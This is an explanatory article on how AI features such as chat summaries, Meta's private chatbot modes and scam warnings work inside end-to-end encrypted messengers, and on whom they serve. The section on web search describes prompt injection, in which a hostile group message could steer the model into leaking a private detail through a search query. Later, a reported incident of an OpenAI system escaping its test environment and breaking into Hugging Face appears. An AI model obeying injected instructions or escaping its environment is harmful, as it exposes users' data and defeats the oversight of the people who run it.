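# AI assistants inside end-to-end encrypted messengers and whom they really serve

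## What end-to-end encryption promises and where AI enters the chat

With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys to read its messages, so the company that carries them handles only scrambled data. Signal, Meta's WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage brought E2EE to ordinary users during the 2010s by making it the default, and billions of people now rely on it.

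Meta, Apple and Google have recently been adding AI to messengers and the phones they run on. These features summarize unread chats, suggest wording, warn of likely scams, blur nude pictures and answer questions about what is on the screen. In practice they all need readable text or images, so they work on a message before the sender's phone encrypts it or after the recipient's phone decrypts it. As a result, encryption alone no longer determines who learns what the message contains.

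### One message, from sender to recipient

Suppose Amira uses WhatsApp to tell her brother Ben the result of a medical test. Her message is *plaintext*, meaning readable content, and at first exists only on her phone. When she presses send, the app encrypts the plaintext into random-looking data and uploads it to WhatsApp's servers, which forward it to Ben's phone. The app on his phone then recovers and displays the plaintext, using a secret key that WhatsApp does not have.

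The two phones are the *endpoints*, the devices on which people write messages or software decrypts them. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) point out in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* that every message passes through the platform, which could read any message that wasn't encrypted first. Chat apps don't show this step, so a message appears to go straight from one endpoint to the other.

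The guarantee on that middle stretch is stricter than most users would guess. Knodel and colleagues define it to mean that nobody except the sender and the intended recipients can learn anything about a message's content. The platform must be unable to tell even which letter the message begins with, or whether it contains a given word. The formal version covers any function of the message. Someone who has the encrypted data and knows the message's length cannot guess the function's value noticeably better than chance with any realistic amount of computing.

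The output of an AI model is also derived from the message. This is true of both a summary and a yes-or-no answer about whether the message looks like a scam. If that answer reaches WhatsApp, the company has learned something that encryption would have withheld, even though no employee has read the message.

E2EE leaves a message's *metadata* visible, meaning the data about it other than its content. To deliver Amira's message, WhatsApp's servers need to know which account it is for, and they can record when it arrived, roughly how large it was and which internet address it came from. Some messengers, Signal among them, take extra steps to collect less of this data. Metadata can reveal a lot: a week of late-night messages to a cancer clinic strongly suggests a worry about cancer. The choice of app can be revealing too. Knodel and colleagues give the example of a messenger popular mainly with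 one political community, where merely having an account hints at a person's views.

End-to-end encryption no longer protects Amira's message once Ben's phone has decrypted it. Ben can take a screenshot, forward the text, or keep a backup that his cloud provider can read, and a court can make him hand over the phone. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes on the blog Cryptography Engineering that the encryption keeps plaintext in transit from everyone except the participants' devices and "anyone the participants or their devices choose to share it with". The words "or their devices" have become the important ones, because a setting that Ben switched on months ago, or that came with his phone, may pass the message to other software without him thinking about it.

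Green separates the technical guarantee from the promise that a user hears. In his example, one member of a WhatsApp group turns on a service that uploads the messages he receives to WhatsApp in readable form. The encryption has worked perfectly for everyone in the group, but Green leaves open whether WhatsApp may still tell the other members that it cannot read their messages.

The recipient's screen raises the same difficulty. Klosowski reported in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (2026) that Signal added a block on screen-reading AI agents to its phone apps in November 2026. But the block protects Amira only if it also works on Ben's device. The anoni.net community notes in *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) that a contact who has turned the protection off, or who reads Signal on a Mac, can still expose the whole conversation.

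### Where the AI runs

The simplest arrangement for privacy is an *on-device model*, an AI model that runs on the user's own phone or computer, so the plaintext can stay there. But phones have limited processing power, memory and battery, and they vary widely. Green contrasts flagship phones, some of which cost $1,400 or more, with Android phones that sell for a couple of hundred dollars or less. Many phones can score a short message for signs of fraud, but summarizing a long group chat, or holding a conversation about it, often requires a larger model on a server.

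Sending messages to an ordinary server for AI processing would undo the encryption, because the server's operator could read them. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but Knodel and Fábrega (2025) judged in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* that these methods could not yet run the large models that AI features use.

Apple and Meta have instead turned to the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer meant to keep its data unreadable to everyone outside it, including the machine's operator. The AI model runs inside the TEE and works on plaintext.

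Ben's phone needs to verify that it is connected to such a machine. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and the phone checks this before it sends anything. A fingerprint means little by itself, so the phone also looks it up in a *transparency log*, a public record that a company can add to but whose existing entries it cannot change. A company that wanted to run altered software, such as a version that copied messages, would have to list that version publicly or fail the phone's check. *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how Meta built its server system for WhatsApp, Private Processing, along these lines. Green considers this protection far weaker than encryption, because it depends on a company getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right, but far better than a server that employees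 can log into.

*Client-side scanning* also happens on the user's device. It checks content against criteria set by someone else, usually to block or report matches. Technically, it can be very similar to an on-device warning.

### The features now in use

The table shows the main kinds of feature as they stood in early December 2026.

| Feature | Who starts it | Where it runs | Who learns the result | Availability |
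|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries (WhatsApp) | The user, after switching the feature on | Meta's servers, in a TEE | The user who asked | Select markets, at WhatsApp's last update in October 2025 |
| Writing help (WhatsApp) | The user, while drafting | Meta's servers, in a TEE | The user | Announced in spring 2025; first release that August, in English |
| Chatbot inside the app (Meta AI in WhatsApp) | The user, by writing to it | Meta's servers; in a TEE for Incognito Chat and Side Chat | The user, and in ordinary Meta AI chats Meta too | Ordinary chats in wide use; Incognito Chat announced in May 2026; Side Chat in limited testing in June 2026 |
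| Scam warnings (WhatsApp's Scam Alert) | Runs by itself once the user has switched it on | The phone | The recipient; Meta gets approximate totals | Rollout from December 8, 2026, English first |
| Nudity warnings (Apple) | Runs by itself; on by default for young children, optional for adults | The phone | The person using the phone | In use since 2021 for children and 2023 for adults |
| System assistants (Siri AI, Gemini) | The user, by asking; some functions run in the background | The phone and the vendor's servers | The user; the vendor's access varies by service | Siri AI in six languages; Gemini's automatic screen reading in English only |

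An AI feature usually processes the words of more people than the one who started it. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) presents it as a privacy benefit that nobody else in the chat can see when someone has asked for a summary. This benefits Ben when he asks for one, but it means Amira gets no notice that her message went to a server. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy gives her a partial remedy by letting users choose which chats AI features may draw on.

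The chatbot row covers quite different data flows under one brand name. In an ordinary chat with Meta AI, Meta's servers receive the user's text and produce the reply. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) describes a test version that lists these conversations, each with its own name and photo, beside the encrypted chats with friends. Incognito Chat looks similar to the user, but Meta (2026) says that it handles those conversations in an environment it cannot access and does not save them. Side Chat, which opens in a panel next to an existing conversation, also involves other people's messages. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI*, the assistant there has the context of what the participants are discussing.

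Reports differ on how far Scam Alert has rolled out. Starks (2026), in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*, wrote that it had fully rolled out on December 8. Pogorelec (2026), in *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*, wrote that the rollout had begun in countries where English is widely spoken, with more languages to follow in 2027. Pogorelec's account is more specific and probably the better guide to whether a given user will find the setting. Google takes a similar approach to phone calls. Its *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes on-device models that analyze a call as it happens and warn the user if, for instance, the caller asks for payment in gift cards.

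System assistants are the hardest to place in a table, because they belong to the phone and can reach into many apps. Siri AI, which arrived with iOS 27, draws on what Apple calls "context", which Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) describes as deeply private data from all of a person's apps. Apple processes this data in Private Cloud Compute, its own TEE-like server system. On Android, Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists both tasks that the user starts and AI that operates in the background. The data a vendor keeps can matter more than where it is processed. In a guide that predates Siri AI, the digital rights group EFF warned that Google by default stored everything people did in Gemini, that human reviewers could look at it, and that Google used it for training. This included WhatsApp messages that users had asked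 Gemini to send.

### Five questions about whom a feature serves

A feature that runs on the phone can serve the phone's owner or someone else. Take a classifier, a program that scores a message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles known scams. When the score passes a threshold, Scam Alert shows Ben a warning. Other software could use the same classifier and threshold to decide when to send a message to the police. Green notes that British proposals for scanning private messages covered fraud, along with terrorism and hate speech, which makes this example less far-fetched.

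Five questions bring out the difference:

1. Who switches it on?
2. Who chooses what it looks for?
3. Who receives the output?
4. Who can change it?
5. Who can check it?

Meta's *How We're Building Scam Alert* (2026) answers all five questions for the warning. Ben switches it on and can switch it off. Meta chooses what it looks for, and trained the model on conversations that users had reported as scams. Only Ben sees the warning. Meta receives only counts of warnings and of what people did next, combined across many users and altered with random noise. The exceptions are when Ben reports the sender or, after marking a chat as trusted, chooses to share the last five messages he received in it. Meta can change the model, but it has to enter every version in a public log before anyone can download it, and the app is built to reject any version missing from the log. Ben can check what the model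 flagged in a record on his phone, and outside researchers can obtain the model and test it.

Even here the user doesn't control everything, since Meta picks the target and writes the updates. Going by Meta's description, Scam Alert is Ben's tool mostly because of the answers to the first and third questions.

Suppose that a law required WhatsApp to run the same model on every phone and report the matches. The legislature would have switched it on, and Ben could not decline. The legislature, or a regulator acting under the law, would decide what counts as a match and could later add to the list. The matches would go to WhatsApp and then to the authorities, perhaps without Ben or the sender ever knowing. If the law let Meta keep publishing the model, researchers might still be able to examine it, but they would learn only which messages it flags, not who reads the reports or what happens to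 the people named in them. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a mistaken report to the police is much harder to take back than a mistaken Scam Alert. Pogorelec notes that legitimate messages can set off Scam Alert, but Ben can then mark the chat as trusted and carry on.

Companies, cryptographers and governments have taken four positions on the five questions. Meta and Apple maintain that AI can run on servers the company itself cannot read, so people can use large models and keep their messages private. A narrower position, the one behind Scam Alert, is that warnings are acceptable if they stay on the phone and nothing leaves it unless the user decides to send it. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argues that an assistant able to read messages before encryption or after decryption makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy, according to the summary in The Next Web's *Signal's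 Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. Supporters of scanning laws in the European Union and Britain want phones or messaging apps to detect abuse, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because encryption keeps the platforms' servers from finding it.

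## The platforms' case: AI on servers that the company cannot read

Meta and Apple begin their case with help that people plainly want, such as finding out whether any of a hundred unread messages matter or writing an awkward reply. Meta says it built Private Processing because the large models behind such help often run on servers rather than phones, and the provider can normally read whatever reaches its servers. In its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 20, 2026), Meta promises that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else".

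The platforms' case is stronger if people would otherwise use an ordinary chatbot. Without a private option, Ben could copy a whole family chat into one in a few seconds. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all store conversation histories by default, so Amira's test result would sit in readable form in an account she may not know exists. A server that processes the message without keeping it is much better for her. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, made a related point about people's own questions. TechCentral quoted him as saying that it doesn't always feel right for people to have to share the information behind a question with the company that runs the AI.

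The strength of this argument depends on how many people would otherwise paste their chats elsewhere. A private summary button removes an exposure if Ben already does this, but creates a small one if he would otherwise have scrolled through the messages himself. A feature one tap away in an app with billions of users will attract many people who would never have pasted their chats into ChatGPT, and for their chats the fair comparison is with using no AI at all.

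The claim about phones is also stronger for some features than for others. Quartz (2026) reported that WhatsApp's summaries ran on smaller models than its newer private chatbot does. Better phones might eventually produce the summaries themselves, but an open-ended conversation about a diagnosis or a loan is harder to move off the server.

### One summary request, there and back

Suppose Ben returns from a weekend away to 140 unread messages in the family group, including Amira's, and asks WhatsApp to summarize them. Meta's threat model covers malicious or compromised insiders, suppliers, and users who attack other users. Many of the steps that follow make most sense as defenses against Meta's own staff.

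Ben's phone first has to show that it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp, because otherwise anyone could flood the service with requests. An ordinary login would reveal to Meta who was asking, so the phone instead collects an *anonymous credential*, a limited-use token that proves the phone has permission without identifying its owner. To keep an insider from issuing Ben a token that is recognizably his, the phone checks its tokens against keys from an outside company, currently the content-delivery firm Fastly.

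Fastly also supplies the public key that the phone uses to encrypt its request to Meta's gateway. If Meta handed out these keys itself, it could give Ben a unique key and identify any request encrypted with it as his.

The sealed request then goes to a relay, again run by Fastly, under a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The relay knows Ben's internet address but cannot read the request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta's gateway, which opens the outer layer, checks the token and picks one of the available TEE machines without knowing who sent the request. An engineer who broke into a single machine could not steer Ben towards it, so to read his messages she would have to compromise the whole system. Meta calls this property *non-targetability*. It depends on Meta and Fastly not pooling what they know. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire,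 2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group identified this dependence as a weakness.

According to the October version of the white paper, however, only some features keep using the relay once the gateway has chosen a machine. Others send their traffic directly over Meta's own network, and Meta may then see the user's internet address. The company says it can still prevent targeting by choosing machines at random from a pool of a minimum size and by limiting retries. The messages stay encrypted on either route, but on the direct one Meta could learn that somebody at Ben's address was using an AI feature, and when.

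Next, the phone checks that it has reached a real TEE. It sends the machine a random number. The machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and its AMD processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the new public key, measurements of the software and a link to the random number. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The fingerprint ties the keys to the TEE, so another computer can't sit in between and read the traffic. The phone also traces the signature back to an AMD root key stored in the app, so an ordinary server can't pose as a TEE.

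A genuine TEE can still run software that doesn't do what Meta claims, and the transparency log is meant to guard against this. Cloudflare, another internet infrastructure company, keeps the log and signs each fingerprint that Meta submits. Ben's phone sends data only to machines whose software has a valid signature. Entries expire after weeks for the basic system and after months for AI models, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours. These measures stop an attacker from bringing back an old version with a known security hole.

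Outside researchers can obtain the programs behind these log entries, but Meta keeps the AI models and the system prompts private and records only their fingerprints. System prompts are the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

The phone sends the messages only after all these checks, and it encrypts them with a temporary key that it shares with the TEE. Meta says the request includes only the messages that Ben asked to have summarized. Inside the TEE, a program called the orchestrator passes them to a language model, which runs in its own TEE, and collects the result. Neither stores the request. Meta also turns off the persistent cache in which a language-model server would otherwise keep intermediate results between requests. A hacker who broke in a week later should therefore find none of Ben's data.

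Staff cannot log in to a production machine to inspect it, and only log lines that match an approved list can leave it. The system may also run classifiers on the input. Meta says it designed the system to hide even the amount of traffic going to these classifiers, because a change in volume could reveal their results.

The summary comes back encrypted, through either the relay or WhatsApp's chat servers, and only Ben's phone can open it. If he has turned on a report that WhatsApp leaves off by default, he can check afterwards what the phone sent, what came back and which TEEs handled it.

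Christakis and Swire call the result "operator-blind processing". Meta still does the computing but has given up the ability to read the data it processes. They add that the encryption now ends inside Meta's data center, so the user depends on the hardware, the code, the chip maker and the relay in a way that two people messaging each other do not. Meta treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope and acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found ways around TEE protections.

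### What web search sends outside

A language model has little information about events after its training, so some features let it search the web. The model writes a query inside the TEE, using the user's question and relevant parts of the conversation. The query then leaves the TEE in plaintext and goes to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company.

Meta limits each search query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. It says it does not link the queries to the user's identity, and it shows the user the exact wording of each query afterwards. Users can turn search off, although WABetaInfo found that it was on by default in WhatsApp's test of Side Chat.

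A diagnosis fits easily within five hundred characters. Suppose Ben asks the assistant what Amira's result means, and the model searches for the name of a rare blood marker together with the drug her doctor suggested. Meta and the search company would then hold a fact taken from an encrypted message, though without a name attached. If the model did include Amira's name, detaching the query from Ben's account would not protect her. Meta says it built the model and its prompts to put as little as possible into a search. That safeguard depends on the model behaving as intended, whereas the rest of the design is meant to avoid relying on anyone's good behavior.

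Web search also creates a tension within the white paper. Meta lists the threat of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI inside a message that it will read. Meta answers that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so an injected instruction exposes nothing to outsiders. Yet it also gives the risk of prompt injection as a reason for allowing only five web search queries. The limit makes sense because a search query sends data outside the system. A hostile message in the family group might, in principle, tell the model to copy a private detail into a query. The user could find the query afterwards, but the detail would already have been sent.

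### Apple's and Google's versions

Apple did this before Meta, announcing Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that were too demanding for an iPhone. Several of its principles, including "non-targetability" and "verifiable transparency", reappear under the same names in Meta's design. Christakis and Swire regard the two systems as essentially the same pattern, in which the hardware attests to the code and the operator has no access to plaintext.

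Apple's and Meta's systems differ mainly in whom the user has to trust. Apple designed its system around its own server chips and operating system, so one company makes the phone, the server and the software that checks one against the other. Meta relies on AMD and NVIDIA for the hardware, Cloudflare for the log and Fastly for the relay. Meta would therefore need help from outsiders to cheat in certain ways, but an attacker also has more companies to target.

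Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, inside a similar sealed environment that the phone can verify. Its first uses were suggestions from Magic Cue, a Pixel 10 feature, and summaries of recordings. At launch it did not cover ordinary conversations in the Gemini app, so a user could have one request handled in a sealed environment and the next stored in a normal account history.

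### Incognito Chat and Side Chat

Until May 2026, WhatsApp used Private Processing for summaries and writing help, but Meta could read questions typed to Meta AI. On May 13, the company announced Incognito Chat to extend that protection to the chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* contrasts the feature with other apps' incognito modes, whose operators can still see the questions and answers.

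Christakis and Swire contrast Meta's system with ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history but reach OpenAI in plaintext. OpenAI can check these chats for safety and may keep them for up to thirty days, during which a court could order the company to hand them over. In theory, Meta cannot produce a transcript because it never had one, but The Next Web pointed out at the launch that no court had yet tested how the system stands up to a subpoena.

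This makes the assistant less convenient. Incognito Chat launched as text only, and Meta AI loses the context of a conversation once the user leaves it. Even within a conversation, the server keeps nothing from one question to the next, so the phone has to resend the earlier exchanges each time. Someone who wants an assistant that can recall last month's symptoms will have to use a less private one, unless Meta finds a way to store such memories on the phone.

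Side Chat applies the same protection to questions about an existing conversation. Ben would swipe left in the family group and ask what one of his aunts meant, without copying anything out or letting the others see his question. Jordan News' *WhatsApp Tests "Side Chat" Feature to Discreetly Consult AI* reports that the panel also suggests prompts based on the chat's content, so some software has presumably read part of the conversation before Ben types anything.

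The feature does not seem to be generally available. In June 2026, WABetaInfo found that "a very small number of users" had it, with no official date for a stable release. TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) still described it as a test on July 2, and no public sign of a wider launch has appeared since.

WhatsApp disables Side Chat in conversations that have disappearing messages or Advanced Chat Privacy switched on. Users can still call the assistant into a group the older way, by typing "@Meta AI", but everyone in the group sees the question and the reply, and Private Processing does not protect either. Users therefore have to remember which of the two ways to reach the same assistant from a chat is private.

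In the week of the Incognito Chat announcement, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for direct messages on Instagram. According to Christakis and Swire, its stated reason was that few people had opted in, although some outside commentators suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. A company that makes itself unable to read messages can later reverse that decision. With Private Processing, the log should at least make a change to the server software visible.

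### If nobody can read the answers

Critics of Incognito Chat object mainly to its privacy. Social Media Today called it reckless, asking what would happen if people used it to learn how to build a bomb, or if Meta AI gave wrong health advice and nobody could see its responses. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks questions to an AI should stay private. But he told the BBC, in remarks carried by MyJoyOnline, that users have to rely heavily on the AI not to mislead them.

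An ordinary chatbot company can search its records when something goes wrong. Automated classifiers flag conversations, human reviewers read some of them, and in serious cases the company may contact the police. None of this is possible if the provider doesn't have the text, a difficulty that Christakis and Swire sum up as "cannot read, cannot moderate."

Some moderation still happens inside the TEE. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and to point a user who mentions suicide towards help. Separate classifiers can trigger a refusal even when the model would have answered, and the system can temporarily block a user who repeatedly tries to get around the rules. Meta sets the thresholds, but it never learns that a particular refusal took place. Christakis and Swire expect moderation to keep failing in the usual ways, for example on ambiguous requests, new tricks for bypassing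 the safeguards, role-play that hides a real intention, and manipulation spread over many messages. Ordinary chatbots have the same failures, but their providers can go back through the conversations to find them, which Meta cannot do here.

The legal consequences may be larger. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies, including cases over the suicides of minors, rest on what the company knew or should have known. Families of people killed at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, in February 2026 have sued OpenAI on such grounds. Monitoring can therefore hurt a company in court, because every flagged conversation is potential evidence that it knew of a danger and failed to act. A company that can't read the conversations avoids creating that evidence. Christakis and Swire think plaintiffs could still argue that Meta should have known enough to reduce the harm, but they expect it to make fewer referrals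 to the police and face substantially less legal exposure.

Meta cannot read an Incognito Chat or the messages between Amira and Ben. But WhatsApp only carries what Amira and Ben write to each other, while in an Incognito Chat Meta's own product writes the replies. Christakis and Swire describe this as a new accountability gap, because the provider produces content that it cannot inspect. Since the conversation disappears by default, a user who acted on bad medical advice may also have no copy to show a doctor or a judge.

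They propose holding Meta accountable for its design choices, namely what it trained the model to refuse and where it set the classifiers' thresholds. The idea is sound, but Meta's decision to keep the models and system prompts private makes it hard to carry out. Researchers can use the log to confirm which versions Meta has registered, but to find out how those versions treat a suicidal teenager, they have to pose as one. This testing is useful, and it would be much easier with access to the model itself.

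Christakis and Swire doubt that providers should normally have access to every prompt, and they do not conclude that Meta should go back to reading everything. They see this as a question of proportion, since the overwhelming majority of these conversations are of no interest to the police. Investigators also have location records, metadata, cloud backups and other sources.

### Watching the model instead of its users

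Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, goes further and objects to the monitoring itself. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, published in late November, he said that AI companies now score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers. He thinks the companies are building the largest surveillance system in history this way, in the name of safety (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

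Marlinspike would rather have the companies watch their models. They would train narrow models, each able to recognize one kind of bad behavior, and use them to check the general-purpose model for harmful tendencies. Cowen asked whether having AI watch AI counts as watching the models, and cited an incident in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Marlinspike maintained that it does.

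Marlinspike has also built Confer, an open-source chatbot based on his principles, which encrypts conversations with a key generated and stored on the user's device. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot*, people with the technical knowledge can check the code running on its servers. Marlinspike objects partly to how the big chatbots look. According to Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem*, he argues that an interface should reflect what is happening underneath. Signal looks like a private conversation because it is one. He told Cowen that an ordinary chatbot, which looks just as private, is really "a huge group chat".

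AInauten's *Signal's Creator Is Helping Encrypt Meta AI*, a digest of technology news, reports that Confer's technology is due to become part of Meta AI. If so, Marlinspike has a stake in the design he is defending, because he is helping Meta build it. That does not make his argument wrong, and his views on surveillance long predate the deal.

His proposal deals fairly well with harmful answers. Meta owns the model behind Incognito Chat and can test it outside the TEE as much as it likes, using invented patients and crises. If the model tends to encourage self-harm or make up drug doses, good tests should often reveal it before a user does. But invented conversations will miss some of what real people say, and Christakis and Swire expect safety to improve more slowly without access to real ones. They see user reports as a partial substitute, since a user can choose to send Meta a conversation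 that went wrong, but someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it.

If a man asks Incognito Chat to help him plan a shooting and the model refuses, it has passed any test of its behavior. But Meta's ordinary systems would hold no record of his request, so nobody at the company could decide whether to call the police.

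## The case for warnings that stay on the phone

Private Processing tries to protect messages after they leave the phone. A narrower case for AI in messengers covers only tasks that can be done on the phone itself. If a model runs on Ben's phone, he chose to switch it on, and only he sees the result, on this view it is an aid to him, much like a spellchecker.

The argument is that surveillance requires another party to learn something. When a note on Ben's phone warns him that a message he can already read looks like a scam, nobody else finds out. While Scam Alert was in beta, *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026), from the security firm Malwarebytes, called it a promising way to add friction to scams without requiring the provider to read private conversations.

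An email provider can filter fraud on its servers because it can read the mail. Encryption prevents WhatsApp from doing the same, so a check on a message's wording has to happen on a phone or inside a sealed server. Google cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that scammers took more than $1 trillion from mobile users in 2024.

### What happens to a suspicious message

Scam Alert left beta on December 8, 2026, after almost four months of limited testing. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS* (2026) describes a gradual release, in which some users may wait weeks for the setting to appear. Once a user turns it on, WhatsApp downloads the model to the phone.

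If Ben has done this and a stranger writes that he must pay a small customs fee for a waiting parcel, the model processes the message because the number is not in his contacts. It estimates how closely the wording and structure of the conversation match known scams.

If the match is close enough, WhatsApp pauses the chat before Ben can type a reply and shows him the warning "This may be a scam". He can see where the sender is messaging from, whether they share any groups, and why the model flagged the message. The sender sees none of this, so a scammer isn't prompted to try a different approach.

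Ben can block the sender, report the chat or carry on. Descriptions differ on whether he can block without reporting. Malwarebytes lists the two separately, but WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* describes an option in the August version that did both. This matters to someone who only wants to block a stranger, because a report can send message content to WhatsApp.

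If Ben marks the chat as trusted, the warning disappears and Scam Alert never flags that chat again. He can then choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages he received there to help it study the apparent mistake. But Ben has decided the sender is genuine, so many of the messages WhatsApp collects this way will come from innocent people, such as a new landlord or a delivery driver. They won't know that a model flagged them or that Ben shared their messages. This doesn't defeat the encryption, since anyone who receives a message can forward it, but only the recipient has the control that Meta promises.

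### One model for everyone

Meta distributes the model separately from the app, which lets it respond to new kinds of scam without waiting for people to update WhatsApp. This also creates a risk that someone with enough power over the system could send one person a model that looks for something other than scams.

Such a model would still show its warnings only to that person, but it could disrupt a journalist's conversations with new sources by flagging them all as scams. If the attacker also managed to read the number of warnings on that phone, a model that reacted only to a particular name would reveal whether a stranger had mentioned it.

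Meta therefore tries to make it impossible to choose who gets which model. Before a release, it computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a document called a manifest. Cloudflare then signs a hash of the manifest with a key Meta does not hold. Phones can download the files only after the signed hash has been added to the public log.

Ben's phone checks the signature, the log entry and every downloaded file. If someone changed a single number in the model, its hash would change and the app would not load the model.

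Logging alone would not prevent targeting, because Meta could log two models and give the second one only to Ben. The download must therefore be anonymous. The phone uses an anonymous credential and a relay, as it does for Private Processing, and sends the request at a random time with nothing in it that identifies Ben.

Experiments also need safeguards. Companies usually test a new version by assigning some of their users to it, which would let an insider assign Ben. With Scam Alert, the server sends the available options and Ben's phone picks one using a random number it generates. Each group must have a minimum size, and Meta can enlarge a group but never shrink it. Otherwise an insider could start with thousands of people and narrow the group until only Ben was left. Experimental models go into the public log too.

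These rules govern who receives a model. To find out whether the model looks only for scams, researchers have to test its published weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

### The counts that leave the phone

In its announcement, which Pogorelec quotes, WhatsApp says that Scam Alert "runs entirely on your phone". The model does, but the counts of warnings and of users' responses leave the phone.

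Meta also says that no record of a scam detection reaches its servers unless the user reports it. That is accurate for detections that could be traced to Ben. But his phone contributes to the totals without requesting his approval each time, and a server has to add up those contributions.

The phone combines its own events into a tally, such as one warning and one block in a day. Before sending the tally to a TEE, it verifies the TEE, as it would for a chat summary, and checks that the privacy settings meet minimum standards set in the app. It then sends the tally through a relay, with no device identifier, at a random time when the phone is idle. Inside the TEE, one program gathers tallies from many phones and another adds them to running totals, then discards the individual tallies. If too few people contributed to a total, the system withholds it.

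The system also adds random noise to each total before WhatsApp sees it, to help hide whether any one person received a warning. Suppose each phone can add at most one warning to a day's total, and the true total is 412 if Ben received a warning and 411 if he didn't. The system adds a random number, usually between −30 and 30, and WhatsApp sees 405, which could have come from either total.

Even an employee who knew about every other phone would learn almost nothing about whether Ben received a warning. The noise was −7 if he did and −6 if he didn't, and both are ordinary draws. The noise here is Laplace noise, a common type, with an average size of 10, so the figure 405 is only about 10% more likely if Ben received no warning. If the employee started at 50%, she should now put the chance that he received one at 47.5%. WhatsApp still gets a useful number, because an error of 10 hardly matters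 in a total of 412, and matters even less in a total of a million.

This protection is called *differential privacy*. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy is lost. In the example, ε is 0.1, so the factor is about 1.105. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. Meta's version allows a small additional margin, δ (delta), and Meta says users will be able to see both settings in the app.

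Noise protects Ben less if the system publishes the same total repeatedly. Someone could recover the true total, 412, by averaging a thousand noisy versions of it. Meta therefore limits how many totals the system releases, and when, so that the combined privacy loss stays below a fixed cap.

Even if warnings stay on the phone, measuring how well they work still relies on a TEE. A breach of this TEE would be far less serious than a breach of the one that summarizes chats, because it would expose tallies without names instead of the messages themselves.

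The counts are also harder to interpret than they look. If a scammer persuades Ben to mark the chat as trusted, his choice counts as evidence that the warning was wrong.

### Google's warnings

Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, has had a similar feature called Scam Detection since 2025. According to Google, it checks only conversations with people who aren't in the user's contacts and does all the processing on the phone. If the user reports a conversation, Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages.

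Google turned this feature on by default, as part of a setting called Spam Protection. The default reaches people who would never look through a settings menu, probably including many of those most at risk. But it also means the feature's defenders can't argue that the user chose the help. They can still argue that only the user sees the result and can switch the feature off.

Google made the opposite choice for phone calls, leaving Scam Detection off by default on the grounds that people expect spoken words to disappear while messages stay on the device. The feature also beeps at the start of a call and during it, so the other person knows it is on. A stranger who texts gets no such signal. The beep is fairer to honest callers, but it also alerts scammers.

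Spam Protection as a whole sends more data off the phone than Scam Detection does. According to a Google help page, the app uploads links to check whether they are malicious, and Google temporarily stores the phone numbers of unknown senders. Google may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages to filter them for phones that can't do it themselves. A link can reveal a good deal, for example if it opens a clinic's booking page.

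Google's warnings also cover other companies' messengers. Android Authority reported in November 2025 that Pixel phones had begun checking notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* says the feature is on by default. The feature runs in an isolated part of the phone and sends no message content to Google unless the user shares it. Because it checks notifications, it can't warn Ben about a message that arrives while he has the chat open. Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026) reports that a September update partly filled this gap in the United States by showing warnings in Google's keyboard while the user is replying.

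In October 2026, Google announced that it was bringing the notification warnings to phones from other makers, including Motorola, OnePlus and Xiaomi (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*). On such a phone, Ben could leave WhatsApp's Scam Alert off and still have a Google model check his WhatsApp notifications. The model could also check his Signal notifications, though Signal has no part in the arrangement. If Google's description is accurate, nobody else learns anything from these checks, but turning off AI in the messenger no longer means that no AI processes the messages.

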